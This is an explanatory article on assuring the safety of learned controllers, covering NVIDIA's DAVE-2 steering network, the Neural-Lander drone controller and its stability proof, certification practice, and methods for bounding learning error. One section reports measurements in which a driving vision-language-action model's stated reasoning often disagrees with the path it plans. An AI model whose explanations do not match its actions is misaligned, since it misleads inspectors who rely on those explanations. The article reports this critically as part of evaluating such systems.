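# Safety assurance of learned end-to-end driving and drone-landing controllers

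## Two learned controllers and what it means to assure them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the throttle, using a rule that an engineer can write on one line. A learned controller contains a neural network, a function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure sets from recorded examples. Nobody writes the network's rule, and in general nobody can work it out from the weights. Safety assurance is the work of giving someone else, typically an authority, good grounds for believing that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. For cruise control, much of that work consists of inspecting the rule, but assuring a network requires other methods.

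What it takes to assure a learned controller depends a good deal on where the network sits in the control system. In DAVE-2, which engineers at NVIDIA built in 2016, a network turns camera images directly into steering commands for a car. In Neural-Lander, which a group based mainly at the California Institute of Technology published in 2018, a network supplies one correction inside an otherwise conventional controller that lands a small four-rotor drone. Both systems are small and old by 2026 standards, and neither is a product. But their designers published enough detail for an outsider to follow the steps from measurement to command, which is rarely true of systems now on the road.

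### The feedback loop

Both controllers run in closed loop, which means that each command moves the machine and so changes the next measurement the controller receives. This allows the controller to correct errors. If a car drifts left, the next camera image shows the drift and the next command can undo it. But a correction that is late or too strong can amplify the error by carrying the car past the centre of the lane. The next correction then has more to undo, and the car weaves.

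Because the controller acts in a loop, its safety is hard to judge from a single command. Suppose it commands a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 metres on a straight road. After three seconds at 20 metres per second, the car has travelled 60 metres and is about 1.8 metres to one side (the distance squared, divided by twice the radius), which puts it well over the line in most lanes. If the controller steers back after half a second, the same initial error is harmless.

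A network trained on recorded driving also faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training data and those it meets in use. The recordings contain only images captured while a human was steering. Once the network steers, its own errors can lead to images unlike any in the recordings. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small deviation takes the car into a state that is rare in the data, where the network does worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

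### DAVE-2: a network that steers

Self-driving cars in 2016 usually relied on separate programs to find the lane markings, plan a path and steer along it. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to replace these programs, and the many "if, then, else" rules that came with them, with end-to-end driving, in which one jointly trained network maps sensor data to a steering command. Their system, DAVE-2, had precedents. ALVINN had steered a car on public roads with a tiny network in 1989. Some ten years before DAVE-2, a radio-controlled model car called DAVE had driven through junk-filled alleys, though it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

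The engineers mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield, at the left, centre and right. While a person drove, they recorded video from the cameras and the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. They stored the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius is infinite on a straight road, but 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. It also does not depend on the geometry of a particular car.

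By late March 2016 they had recorded about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, with some highway data from four other states. The recordings included tunnels, unpaved roads, snow, fog and night driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at ten frames per second, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not favour going straight.

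Good driving alone makes poor training data because it contains few examples of a car in the wrong place, so Bojarski and colleagues created some. The left and right cameras supplied two real off-centre views. For other shifts, and for all rotations, the engineers warped the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and trees. They drew the size of each disturbance at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They then labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds, a command that no driver had given. This is the closest thing in DAVE-2 to a written rule about recovery, but it is in the training data, where someone reviewing the software would not find it. The right curve for a two-second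 return also depends on the car's speed, which the network does not receive.

The network has nine layers. The first only rescales the image and does not change in training. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into one number, the proposed 1/r. Because each filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, the network needs only about 250,000 parameters for its roughly 27 million connections. Training is a form of imitation learning. It adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's steering and the label, averaged over all N training images.

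mean squared error = (1/N) · Σ (network's 1/r − labelled 1/r)²

This measure does not account for the consequences of an error. The gentle unwanted curve in the calculation above is an error of 0.001 in 1/r, which adds one millionth to the sum whether the car is on an empty straight road or beside a parked lorry.

In use, the network computes a steering command from the centre camera's image 30 times a second. It has no memory of earlier frames and does not control speed or brakes. Its designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the later layers to steer, but they concede that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. An engineer has no guarantee that any particular part of the network represents a fact such as "lane edge, 1.2 metres to the left".

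NVIDIA later renamed the system PilotNet and studied which parts of the image govern its steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) traced the strongest activations back through the layers to lane lines, the lower edges of cars, and grass at the roadside. When they shifted only those regions sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and far more than when they shifted only the rest. This is decent evidence that the network usually responds to the road. But the result is a median over 200 images, and the bad cases matter more for assurance. The paper also says that the system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention.

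### Neural-Lander: a network that corrects the physics

A drone hovering close to the floor gets more lift than it would at the same rotor speed higher up, because the air its rotors push down cannot escape freely. A controller that does not allow for this extra lift, called ground effect, tends to leave the drone floating just above the surface. Formulas for ground effect exist, but *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) points out that they assume steady airflow, and the air under a landing drone is rarely steady.

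Their starting point is Newton's second law for the drone's motion:

m · dv/dt = m · g + R · f_u + f_a

The left side is mass times acceleration. On the right, m · g is gravity. The term f_u is the thrust that a simple model predicts from the rotor speeds, and R turns it to match the drone's tilt. Everything that the simple model leaves out, ground effect and air drag included, goes into f_a. Nobody has a good formula for f_a, but after a flight anyone with the recordings can compute it, since every other term is known or measured:

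f_a = m · dv/dt − m · g − R · f_u

Shi and colleagues had a pilot fly a 1.47-kilogram drone by hand for about 350 seconds in a room where 17 motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The drone manoeuvred at heights between 5 centimetres and 1.5 metres for the first 250 seconds, then moved about at random for the rest of the flight. This gave them pairs of a state (height, velocity, tilt, motor commands) and the force f_a that had acted in that state. They used these pairs to train a network with four hidden layers to predict the force from the state. The prediction, written f̂_a, is the learned dynamics, a network's estimate of the forces that the physics model leaves out. They trained the network offline, so its weights stay fixed in flight. During training they also capped its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input, to keep the predicted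 force from jumping when the state changes slightly.

The controller around the network is conventional. At each step it calculates the force that it wants from the rotors, f_d:

f_d = m · dv_r/dt − K_v · s − m · g − f̂_a

The reference velocity v_r is the planned velocity plus a correction for position error. The first term is the force needed to follow v_r. In the second term, s is the difference between the drone's actual velocity and v_r, and the engineers choose K_v to set how strongly the controller corrects that difference. The third term counteracts gravity. The last term subtracts the network's estimate, so if the network predicts one newton of extra lift near the floor, the controller commands one newton less from the rotors.

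The force f_a depends on the motor commands, which the controller has not yet computed, so the controller gives the network the commands from the preceding time step. Once the controller has f_d, ordinary control code converts that force into a total thrust and a tilt, and then into speeds for the four motors.

### Where the network sits

In DAVE-2, the network is the whole steering controller, so without it nothing steers the car. In Neural-Lander, the network supplies one of four terms, f̂_a, and engineers have understood the other three for decades. If f̂_a is set to zero, the equation still describes a working flight controller. Shi and colleagues used almost exactly that controller as their baseline, and it flies but lands less precisely. For the drone, engineers can therefore reason about what happens when the network is wrong by some amount, without knowing why it is wrong. The error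 acts as a leftover force, f_a − f̂_a, and the group proved that, under stated assumptions, the drone then stays within a calculable distance of its planned path.

The network only supplies a correction, but Shi and colleagues report that without the cap on its Lipschitz constant, the controller could produce unexpected outputs and crash the drone.

The two networks also do different jobs. Neural-Lander gets its position from external cameras, and it does not choose a landing spot or check whether a child is standing there. DAVE-2 has to extract everything it uses from pixels, which is the harder part of driving. The force on a drone at a given instant is a physical quantity, so a measurement can show that Neural-Lander's prediction is off by 0.3 newtons. Steering has no single right answer to check against, because a camera image of a road is paired only with what one person did, and another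 good driver might have steered differently. The difference in guarantees therefore comes partly from the problem, and a better architecture might not have been enough to give DAVE-2 the guarantees that Neural-Lander has.

### The terms of assurance

Engineers and regulators use a few words in fixed senses, and a small aviation example illustrates most of them. Helicopters have no sensor that measures their own weight. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that uses recorded flight data to estimate the weight during takeoff.

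The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the weight estimator, it is a list of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each with a lower and an upper limit. When a reading falls outside its limits, the system marks its output as invalid. For a road vehicle, the ODD might be a mapped area of a city, like the one in which Waymo began its driverless taxi service in Austin (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). DAVE-2's designers stated no ODD, and it would be hard to define one as limits on the network's input, because conditions such as "light fog" or "unpaved" are not ranges of pixel values.

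Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Valot and colleagues require an average error below 3 percent of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight on data not used in training, which can be verified by running the test. Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones. Testing against the 3 percent limit can't show whether that limit is strict enough for a terrain warning to come in time, so that is a question of validation.

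A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One for Neural-Lander might claim that the drone can land on a flat indoor floor without tipping over. That claim would rest on the mathematical proof, test flights to show that the proof's assumption about the network's error holds at landing heights, and evidence that the motion-capture system does not fail during descent. Setting out the argument this way shows which support is weakest, which here is probably the test flights or the motion-capture evidence rather than the proof.

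Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable rules. It can include limits that the operator must follow, such as a helicopter's maximum takeoff weight.

### Why tracing code to requirements does not fit

Aviation has long relied on written records to assure software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write requirements, break them into more detailed ones, write code to satisfy those, and record the links in both directions. At the stricter levels, a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it helps satisfy. Tests are based on the requirements, and recording which lines they run exposes code that no requirement called for.

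The code that runs DAVE-2's network is short and consists mainly of multiplications and additions. A reviewer could trace all of it to requirements of the form "compute layer three", and processing a single image would run practically every line. But this would not show whether the car stays on the road in a bend, which depends on the network's 250,000 weights. No requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.031 rather than 0.029, and changing it alters the steering slightly across a great many images.

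*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the same complaint that the requirements document does not specify the weights, so there is no detailed design to trace. It also blames a lack of determinism, arguing that the same input need not give the same output. That seems wrong for these two controllers, because their weights are fixed in use and identical inputs give identical commands. Valot and colleagues even require the network on the helicopter's computer to match the trained original bit for bit. The better diagnosis is that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper quotes this from a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, whose joint project ran from July 2020 to May 2021.

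Valot and colleagues separate the weight estimator's code from its data. They treat the algorithm's code as the old standard demands and manage the network's learned weights as a separate data item, so that retraining leaves the code and its paper trail untouched. They concede that nobody can specify the correct output for a given input, so they set statistical targets for the behaviour the weights produce: the 3 percent average error, and enough test data for 99 percent confidence that the true average error lies within a twentieth of the measured one. They can still set some requirements that apply to every permitted input. They aim to keep the network's internal values from overflowing the computer's number range by replacing parts of the network with functions that cut off at fixed limits.

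This division of labour is sensible and may be sufficient for a weight estimate. But an average is a weak guarantee for a steering command, because the error can average 3 percent and still be very large once in ten thousand takeoffs. EASA calls the wider approach learning assurance, meaning evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model meet their requirements. Neural-Lander is the easier of the two controllers to fit into this approach, because engineers can write down its control law, derive it from a requirement and trace it into code. Only f̂_a needs the new kind of evidence.

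### End-to-end driving since DAVE-2

Developers of road vehicles have moved the other way, giving networks more of the driving. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Companies now commonly train a network first by imitation, the method used for DAVE-2, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the network for good outcomes. The reinforcement learning often uses simulated emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage.

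The output has also changed, and most current research systems now produce a planned path for a separate controller to follow. Guan and colleagues explain that this is attractive because a program can test a path for collisions, for leaving the road and for harsh manoeuvres before the car acts on it, whereas a steering command alone offers little to test. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and plans about six seconds ahead as 64 pairs of an acceleration and a curvature. Curvature is the same quantity as DAVE-2's 1/r, but Alpamayo-R1 outputs a sequence of future values instead of one for the present moment, and it controls speed too.

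Many systems also expose intermediate outputs such as detected objects or a map of the lanes. Some of these are used only in training, and a safety check can use only those that remain available while driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that still produces objects and road layouts, with a separate layer on the vehicle to verify each proposed path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are pursuing that approach. But NVIDIA, which sells end-to-end driving software, similarly pairs the end-to-end network in its production system with a second, safety-certified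 set of programs for perception and planning.

The newest designs are vision-language-action models, which produce written reasoning as well as a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, writes a sentence such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck" and then plans. NVIDIA says developers can inspect this reasoning and use it in safety validation. These models are also much larger than earlier designs. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super, from August 2026, is three times the size of its 10-billion-parameter predecessors, and expects developers to distil it into smaller models that run in the car.

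That would be very useful if the car did what the sentence said. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a model's text said left or right, and checked on which side the planned path ended. The two agreed in 187 of 202 scenes for a model called AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155, slightly less than half, for Alpamayo 1.5. The measure is crude, since on a bend a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it was heading. But bends alone seem unlikely to explain why the typical end points of Alpamayo's "left" and "right" paths were only one centimetre apart.

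The architecture makes such a gap possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of Alpamayo that generates the path draws on the language model's internal record of everything it has processed, including camera images, so image information can affect the path without going through the sentence. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the stated decision, Alpamayo 1.5's path moved less than a fifth as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. But when they erased an object from the images, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. An inspector could therefore learn something from these sentences about what the model has detected, but much less about where the car will go.

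## The stability proof for the drone-landing controller

Shi and colleagues proved that, if three assumptions hold, the distance between a drone controlled by Neural-Lander and its planned path shrinks exponentially until the drone is inside an error ball, a region around the path whose radius is given by a short formula. The formula includes the network's worst-case error, which the group never measured. The proof is short and mostly standard control theory.

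### Capping how sharply the network responds

The proof needs a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer of Neural-Lander's network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Every layer except the last then replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. Multiplying by W can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most σ(W), the matrix's largest singular value, and ReLU never stretches a difference. The layers act one after another, so their stretching factors multiply. With four hidden layers there are five matrices, and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network cannot exceed

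σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · σ(W₃) · σ(W₄) · σ(W₅)

This product can greatly overstate the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product is 4, but the two layers together stretch nothing. The advantage of the product is that engineers can enforce it. Shi and colleagues chose an intended constant γ and rescaled every matrix during training:

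rescaled W = (W / σ(W)) · γ^(1/5)

Dividing each weight matrix W by σ(W) brings its largest singular value to 1. Multiplying each matrix by the fifth root of γ then makes the product of the five matrices' largest singular values exactly γ. This procedure, called spectral normalization, caps the network's Lipschitz constant for every possible input, including states in which nobody has flown the drone. The cap limits how fast the prediction changes but doesn't make it accurate. For example, a useless network that always predicts zero force satisfies the cap, because its Lipschitz constant is zero.

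### Reducing the problem to one error

The theorem concerns the position error p̃, the drone's actual position minus its planned one. The control law works with s, the drone's velocity minus the reference velocity v_r. The position correction in v_r is −Λ · p̃, where Λ sets its strength, so

s = dp̃/dt + Λ · p̃

If s is zero, the position error decays exponentially, so driving s to zero brings the drone back to its path. Controlling s is easier than controlling position because forces act on s directly.

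Now put the control law's desired force f_d into Newton's law in place of the rotor force. Gravity and the reference acceleration cancel, which leaves

m · ds/dt = −K_v · s + (f_a − f̂_a)

The first term on the right acts like drag, always pulling s towards zero, while the network's error acts as an outside force on the drone. A constant force of 0.5 newtons against a gain of 4 would hold s at 0.125 metres per second. The error ball comes from a more careful version of this calculation.

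### A command that depends on itself

Because f̂_a depends on the motor command that it helps to calculate, the controller gives the network the preceding command. Write u for the command (the squares of the four motor speeds) and B₀ for the matrix that converts it into a total thrust and three torques. Each step of the calculation is then

u_k = B₀⁻¹ · (desired thrust and torques, using f̂_a at u_(k−1))

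Repeating this step leads to the right command only if the repetitions converge. To check, start from two different commands. The network's two predictions differ by at most L_a times the difference between the commands, where L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant, and B₀⁻¹ stretches that by at most σ(B₀⁻¹). So if

σ(B₀⁻¹) · L_a < 1

every repetition brings the two commands closer together, and any starting command leads to the same unique solution. Mathematicians call such a step a contraction. If the product is 0.5, ten repetitions shrink a discrepancy about a thousandfold. If it is above 1, repetitions can drive the commands apart. That may be why the drone could crash without spectral normalization, although Shi and colleagues offer no diagnosis.

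This argument holds the drone's state fixed while the step repeats. In flight, the controller performs one repetition per time step and the drone moves between repetitions, so the network always receives a slightly outdated command. The theorem deals with this lag by assumption.

### The error ball

Shi and colleagues assume that the planned position, velocity and acceleration stay within finite limits. They also assume that the command changes by at most ρ · ‖s‖ from one step to the next, where ‖s‖ is the size of s and ρ is a small positive number. Finally, they assume that the network's error is at most some number ε_m for all the states and commands under consideration.

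The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling as the system moves, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. With such a function one can show that a system approaches its target without solving its equations of motion. Shi and colleagues use

V = ½ · m · ‖s‖²

which is the formula for kinetic energy with s in place of velocity. The feedback term lowers V at a rate of at least λ_min(K_v) · ‖s‖², where λ_min(K_v), the smallest eigenvalue of K_v, is the gain in the direction that the controller corrects most weakly. The out-of-date command can raise V at a rate of up to L_a · ρ · ‖s‖², and the network's error can raise it at up to ε_m · ‖s‖. Adding these up gives

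dV/dt ≤ −(λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ) · ‖s‖² + ε_m · ‖s‖

As long as the gain λ_min(K_v) is larger than L_a ρ, the squared term dominates when s is large. V then has to fall whenever ‖s‖ is above ε_m / (λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ), so s shrinks to that size or below, at a rate of (λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ) / m. Dividing by λ_min(Λ) converts the limit on s into a limit on position error:

radius of the error ball = ε_m / (λ_min(Λ) · (λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ))

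The paper writes this as the value the error approaches, but the argument gives only an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller.

The inputs to this example are invented, except for the drone's mass of 1.47 kilograms. Let ε_m be 0.5 newtons, about 3.5 percent of the drone's weight, and let λ_min(K_v) = 4, L_a ρ = 0.5 and λ_min(Λ) = 1.5. Then s settles to within 0.5 / (4 − 0.5), or about 0.14 metres per second, and the position error to within about 0.095 metres. The rate for s is 3.5 / 1.47, or about 2.4 per second, so the part of s above its limit halves roughly every 0.3 seconds. The position error converges more slowly, at 1.5 per second.

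Doubling the gain to 8 would shrink the ball to about 4.4 centimetres, and according to the formula, a gain of 80 would shrink it further. Engineers would stop much sooner, because a high gain also amplifies sensor noise and requires faster tilts than the drone can manage, effects that the equations leave out.

The theorem also holds if the network has learned nothing. If f̂_a is zero, then L_a is zero, ε_m becomes the largest disturbance force, and the theorem gives an error ball for the conventional controller. With the gains in the example, the network shrinks the ball only if its worst error is below 87.5 percent of the worst disturbance. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), which describes a successor to Neural-Lander that adapts in flight, contains a similar corollary that its tracking bound holds even if the learned part contributes nothing.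 This is useful in a safety argument because a poor network weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it.

### How well the assumptions hold

The limits on the planned path are easy to meet, because engineers choose the path.

The limit on command changes is less well supported, since Shi and colleagues justify it with what they describe as intuition. They bound the change in the command by a sum of several terms, then neglect the terms that come from the drone's changing state. They do so because the attitude controller, which sets the drone's tilt, updates more than 100 times a second and the motor-speed control more than 5,000 times, compared with about 10 for the position controller. The remaining terms suggest that successive commands soon differ by no more than a small constant. But the assumption requires the difference to be zero whenever s is zero. Taken literally, that is false,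 because a drone that follows a curved descent perfectly has s = 0 and still has to keep changing its motor speeds.

The repair looks simple. If the command can also change by a fixed amount c at each step, the same proof works with ε_m + L_a · c in place of ε_m, and the ball grows a little. If L_a · c were 0.1 newtons, the 9.5 centimetres in the example would become 11.4.

The assumption about the learning error matters much more, because the radius of the ball is proportional to ε_m. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that networks generalize well to new data from almost the same distribution as the training data. Such evidence mostly concerns typical errors, whereas ε_m is the worst error in the set. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) calls the assumption strong because the network has to be accurate at points it has never seen, and researchers often find small input changes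 that make networks fail badly. The survey leaves open whether a Lipschitz cap is enough to prevent such failures.

The cap seems to help. The training flights included vertical speeds of up to 1 metre per second. When Shi and colleagues plotted predictions for descents of up to 2 metres per second, the capped network's predictions were much smoother than those of a network without the cap. But they compared the two networks' predictions only with each other, so the plot doesn't show whether the smoother ones were more accurate.

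Bounding ε_m properly would take dense data and a fact about the air. Take a state and command for which nobody has recorded the force, and let d be the distance to the nearest recorded one. Between the two points the true force can change by at most L_true · d, where L_true is the Lipschitz constant of the true aerodynamic force, and the prediction can change by at most L_a · d. Therefore

ε_m ≤ (largest error at a recorded point) + (L_true + L_a) · (largest distance d)

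*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) derives nearly the same bound, but uses the Lipschitz constant of the error itself instead of the sum. For example, suppose only height varies, the largest recorded error is 0.2 newtons, the force and the prediction each change by at most 10 newtons per metre, and every height is within a centimetre of a recorded one. Then ε_m is at most 0.4 newtons.

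But Neural-Lander's network has 12 inputs. A 350-second training flight with 100 measurements a second yields about 35,000 points, which would cover fewer than three values per input if spread evenly over a 12-dimensional grid. A landing drone stays roughly upright and close to hovering thrust, so the region that matters is far smaller, but someone would have to define that region and fill it with data.

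Spectral normalization supplies L_a, but engineers cannot control L_true. No finite set of measurements can rule out a sharp change between two of them, such as the sudden loss of ground effect when a drone crosses the edge of a table. Knuth and colleagues estimate their constant statistically by finding the steepest slope in each of many batches of sampled pairs, fitting a distribution to these maxima, and using a confidence interval to set a value that probably exceeds the true constant. Their stated probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The method can also fail if the same input can give different outputs, because the slope between two such measurements is infinite. This is a serious problem for a drone near the floor, because the network's inputs describe the drone but not the swirling air underneath it, so the same height, velocity, tilt and command can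 come with different forces. A usable bound would need an extra allowance for that variation.

The equations also depend on premises that are missing from the list of assumptions. One is that the controller knows the drone's position and velocity, which motion-capture cameras measured in the laboratory. With a gain of 4, a velocity error of 0.05 metres per second would produce 0.2 newtons of unwanted force, 40 percent of ε_m in the example. A position error would make the drone settle around the wrong place. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) points out that the usual Gaussian model puts no upper limit on sensor noise, so a theorem about bounded errors gives no guarantee under it.

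Shi and colleagues also assume in their proof that a separate attitude controller points the drone's thrust in the commanded direction. The rotors push only along the drone's own axis, so the drone has to tilt before it can push sideways. A tilt error of 3 degrees while hovering misdirects about 0.75 newtons of thrust, which is more than ε_m in the example. This gap is still common eight years later. The theorem in the *Actuator-Lag-Aligned* paper also covers only the drone's movement through space, and the paper states that it does not establish the stability of the attitude loop or of the complete chain of controllers running in discrete time steps.

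Finally, the motors must be able to deliver the force. In *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026) simulated a simple car with a feedback controller that was stable in theory. The controller consistently failed because it commanded turning rates beyond the actuator's limit and the errors accumulated.

### Why a stable drone can still crash

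Stability here means that the drone ends up close to its planned path and stays there, whereas safety means that it never enters a prohibited state. A stable drone can still crash if its planned path goes through an obstacle, or if it hits something while a large initial error is still shrinking. A drone that wanders around an empty room without ever settling is unstable but may be safe.

Liu, Shi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Neural-Lander's, use nearly the same controller in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019). Their safety condition for landing is that the drone's downward speed must be below 1 metre per second when its height reaches zero. The stability theorem can help establish this. In the example above, if Λ is equal in all directions, the velocity error eventually stays below 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.095, or about 0.29 metres per second. A planned descent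 slower than 0.71 metres per second would then satisfy the condition. But the drone may be 9.5 centimetres lower than planned and could touch the floor early, so the planned speed has to stay below this limit throughout the last 9.5 centimetres of the planned descent. The limit is also only as reliable as the figure for ε_m. Barrier functions, which runtime monitors use, address such conditions more directly.

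### Estimating the learning error from data

Liu and colleagues also try to replace the unknown ε_m with something a computer can calculate. They train a network to predict the unknown force together with its own uncertainty, and they choose the prediction that performs best against the worst force law still compatible with the data. They prove a bound on the average squared error along a new flight path. The bound grows with the largest ratio of a state's frequency on the new path to its frequency in the training data. If the drone spends ten times the share of its time just above the floor in a fast landing as it did in training, the bound is at least ten times as large. The drone therefore starts with slow landings and speeds up in small steps, collecting data as it goes.

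However, computing the error ball requires a maximum error, and the group's bound on that maximum again contains the Lipschitz constant of the true force. In its experiments, the group uses neither bound and sets ε_m to the largest standard deviation that the network predicts along the path. A Gaussian error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time, so the margin is thin where the predicted standard deviation is largest. The drone landings took place only in simulation.

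A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and a standard deviation at every point, has stronger theoretical guarantees. Its standard deviation grows with distance from the data. Under certain conditions, the error stays below β standard deviations at all points at once, with a probability that the user chooses. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to fly a simulated two-dimensional drone over a hill with an unknown ground effect, starting from 52 measurements. The controller plans several seconds ahead, surrounds the planned path with a tube that widens where the model is uncertain, and keeps the whole tube clear of the ground.

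Calculating β requires an upper limit on a norm of the unknown force. This norm roughly measures how large the force is and how sharply it varies. Dubied and colleagues acknowledge that good limits are generally hard to obtain, and in the example they simply set β to 3. They also take the limits on the force's slope from the true force in the simulator, which nobody could do for a real drone.

Later papers have improved parts of this method. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives tighter bounds for measurements whose noise has a known limit, but its drone example has a single input, the tilt angle. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) turns a probabilistic error bound into a tracking bound that includes the drone's attitude, which Neural-Lander's theorem leaves out. That bound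 applies only while the drone stays inside a fixed region of states. *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (2026) assumes a known function that bounds the learning error with a chosen probability. A bound that grows where data are thin is better than a single unexplained ε_m, but an engineer still has to supply some fact about the air that the data do not contain.

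Conformal prediction seems to avoid this requirement, since it doesn't use a Lipschitz constant or a norm. Engineers set aside some recorded data, measure the model's error on each example, and sort the errors. If there are 99 errors, the next one has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. This guarantee requires only that the new error be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely.

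Hirano and Tsukamoto use such a percentile in place of ε_m and obtain an error ball similar in form to Neural-Lander's. Their guarantee has to hold over a sequence of steps, so they divide the permitted failure probability among them. For 95 percent confidence over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9 percent, which requires at least 999 recorded errors. They tested the method on a real flapping-wing drone flying circles of half-metre radius, and its tracking error stayed below the calculated bound throughout.

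The proof's weak point is its assumption that the calibration errors and the errors in flight are exchangeable. A closed-loop controller influences which states the drone visits, so changing the controller or the flight path can change the errors. Hirano and Tsukamoto also generated their calibration errors with a learned simulator of the drone, and nothing guarantees that errors in real flight follow the same pattern. They state that the guarantee holds only within the calibration distribution, and that large unfamiliar disturbances or worn hardware could invalidate it. A landing drone faces this kind of change in conditions when it descends from open air into ground effect.

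In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) update the bound during flight to cover the combined effect of disturbances and learning error, and they test the method on a simulated drone with a deep network. Their guarantee limits how often the bound fails over a long period, but all the failures could occur in the few seconds of a landing.

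### When the controller itself is a network

Shi and colleagues could write down a Lyapunov function by hand because the controller around their network is conventional. When a network chooses the commands, there is usually no obvious candidate function. Researchers therefore train a second network as the candidate, then try to prove that it meets the conditions for a Lyapunov function.

Samples alone cannot do this, since the function has to fall at every state in a continuous region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) builds the Lyapunov network so that it is automatically zero at the target and positive elsewhere, which means only the decrease has to be proved. The paper divides the region into cells and uses an optimization program to compute an upper limit on the change in V within each cell.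 If the limit is negative in every cell, V always falls. The paper then picks a level c lower than any value V takes just outside the checked region. A system that starts with V below c can never leave the region, because leaving would require V to rise. The test systems are a pendulum and a path-tracking problem. The checks leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in V is too slight to verify numerically, so they can show that the system ends up near the target, but not that it converges to it exactly.

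The computation these proofs require grows quickly with the number of state variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, needed about 21 hours to verify a controller that balances a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables. For a two-dimensional drone with six, they proved in 58 hours only that the drone never leaves a certain set of states. For a three-dimensional drone with twelve, they simulated more than a million flights from within the set, and all of them converged. But a search could still often find states where the Lyapunov function failed to fall, so the flights are good evidence of stability but not a proof. Zhouxing Shi (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, included the verifier's bounds in training for a two-dimensional drone, which cut verification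 time by a factor of 11 and enlarged the certified region by a factor of 164.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (*Hyperlyve*, 2026) divide the state space along the Lyapunov network's creases, so that the function is flat within each piece and easier to check. They certified a neural controller for a two-joint robot arm with four state variables in 53 minutes, while three competing tools ran out of time or failed. They also proved that checking a Lyapunov network of this kind is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case. Some checks can still be much faster, such as that of a ten-variable epidemic model without a neural controller, which took 77 seconds.

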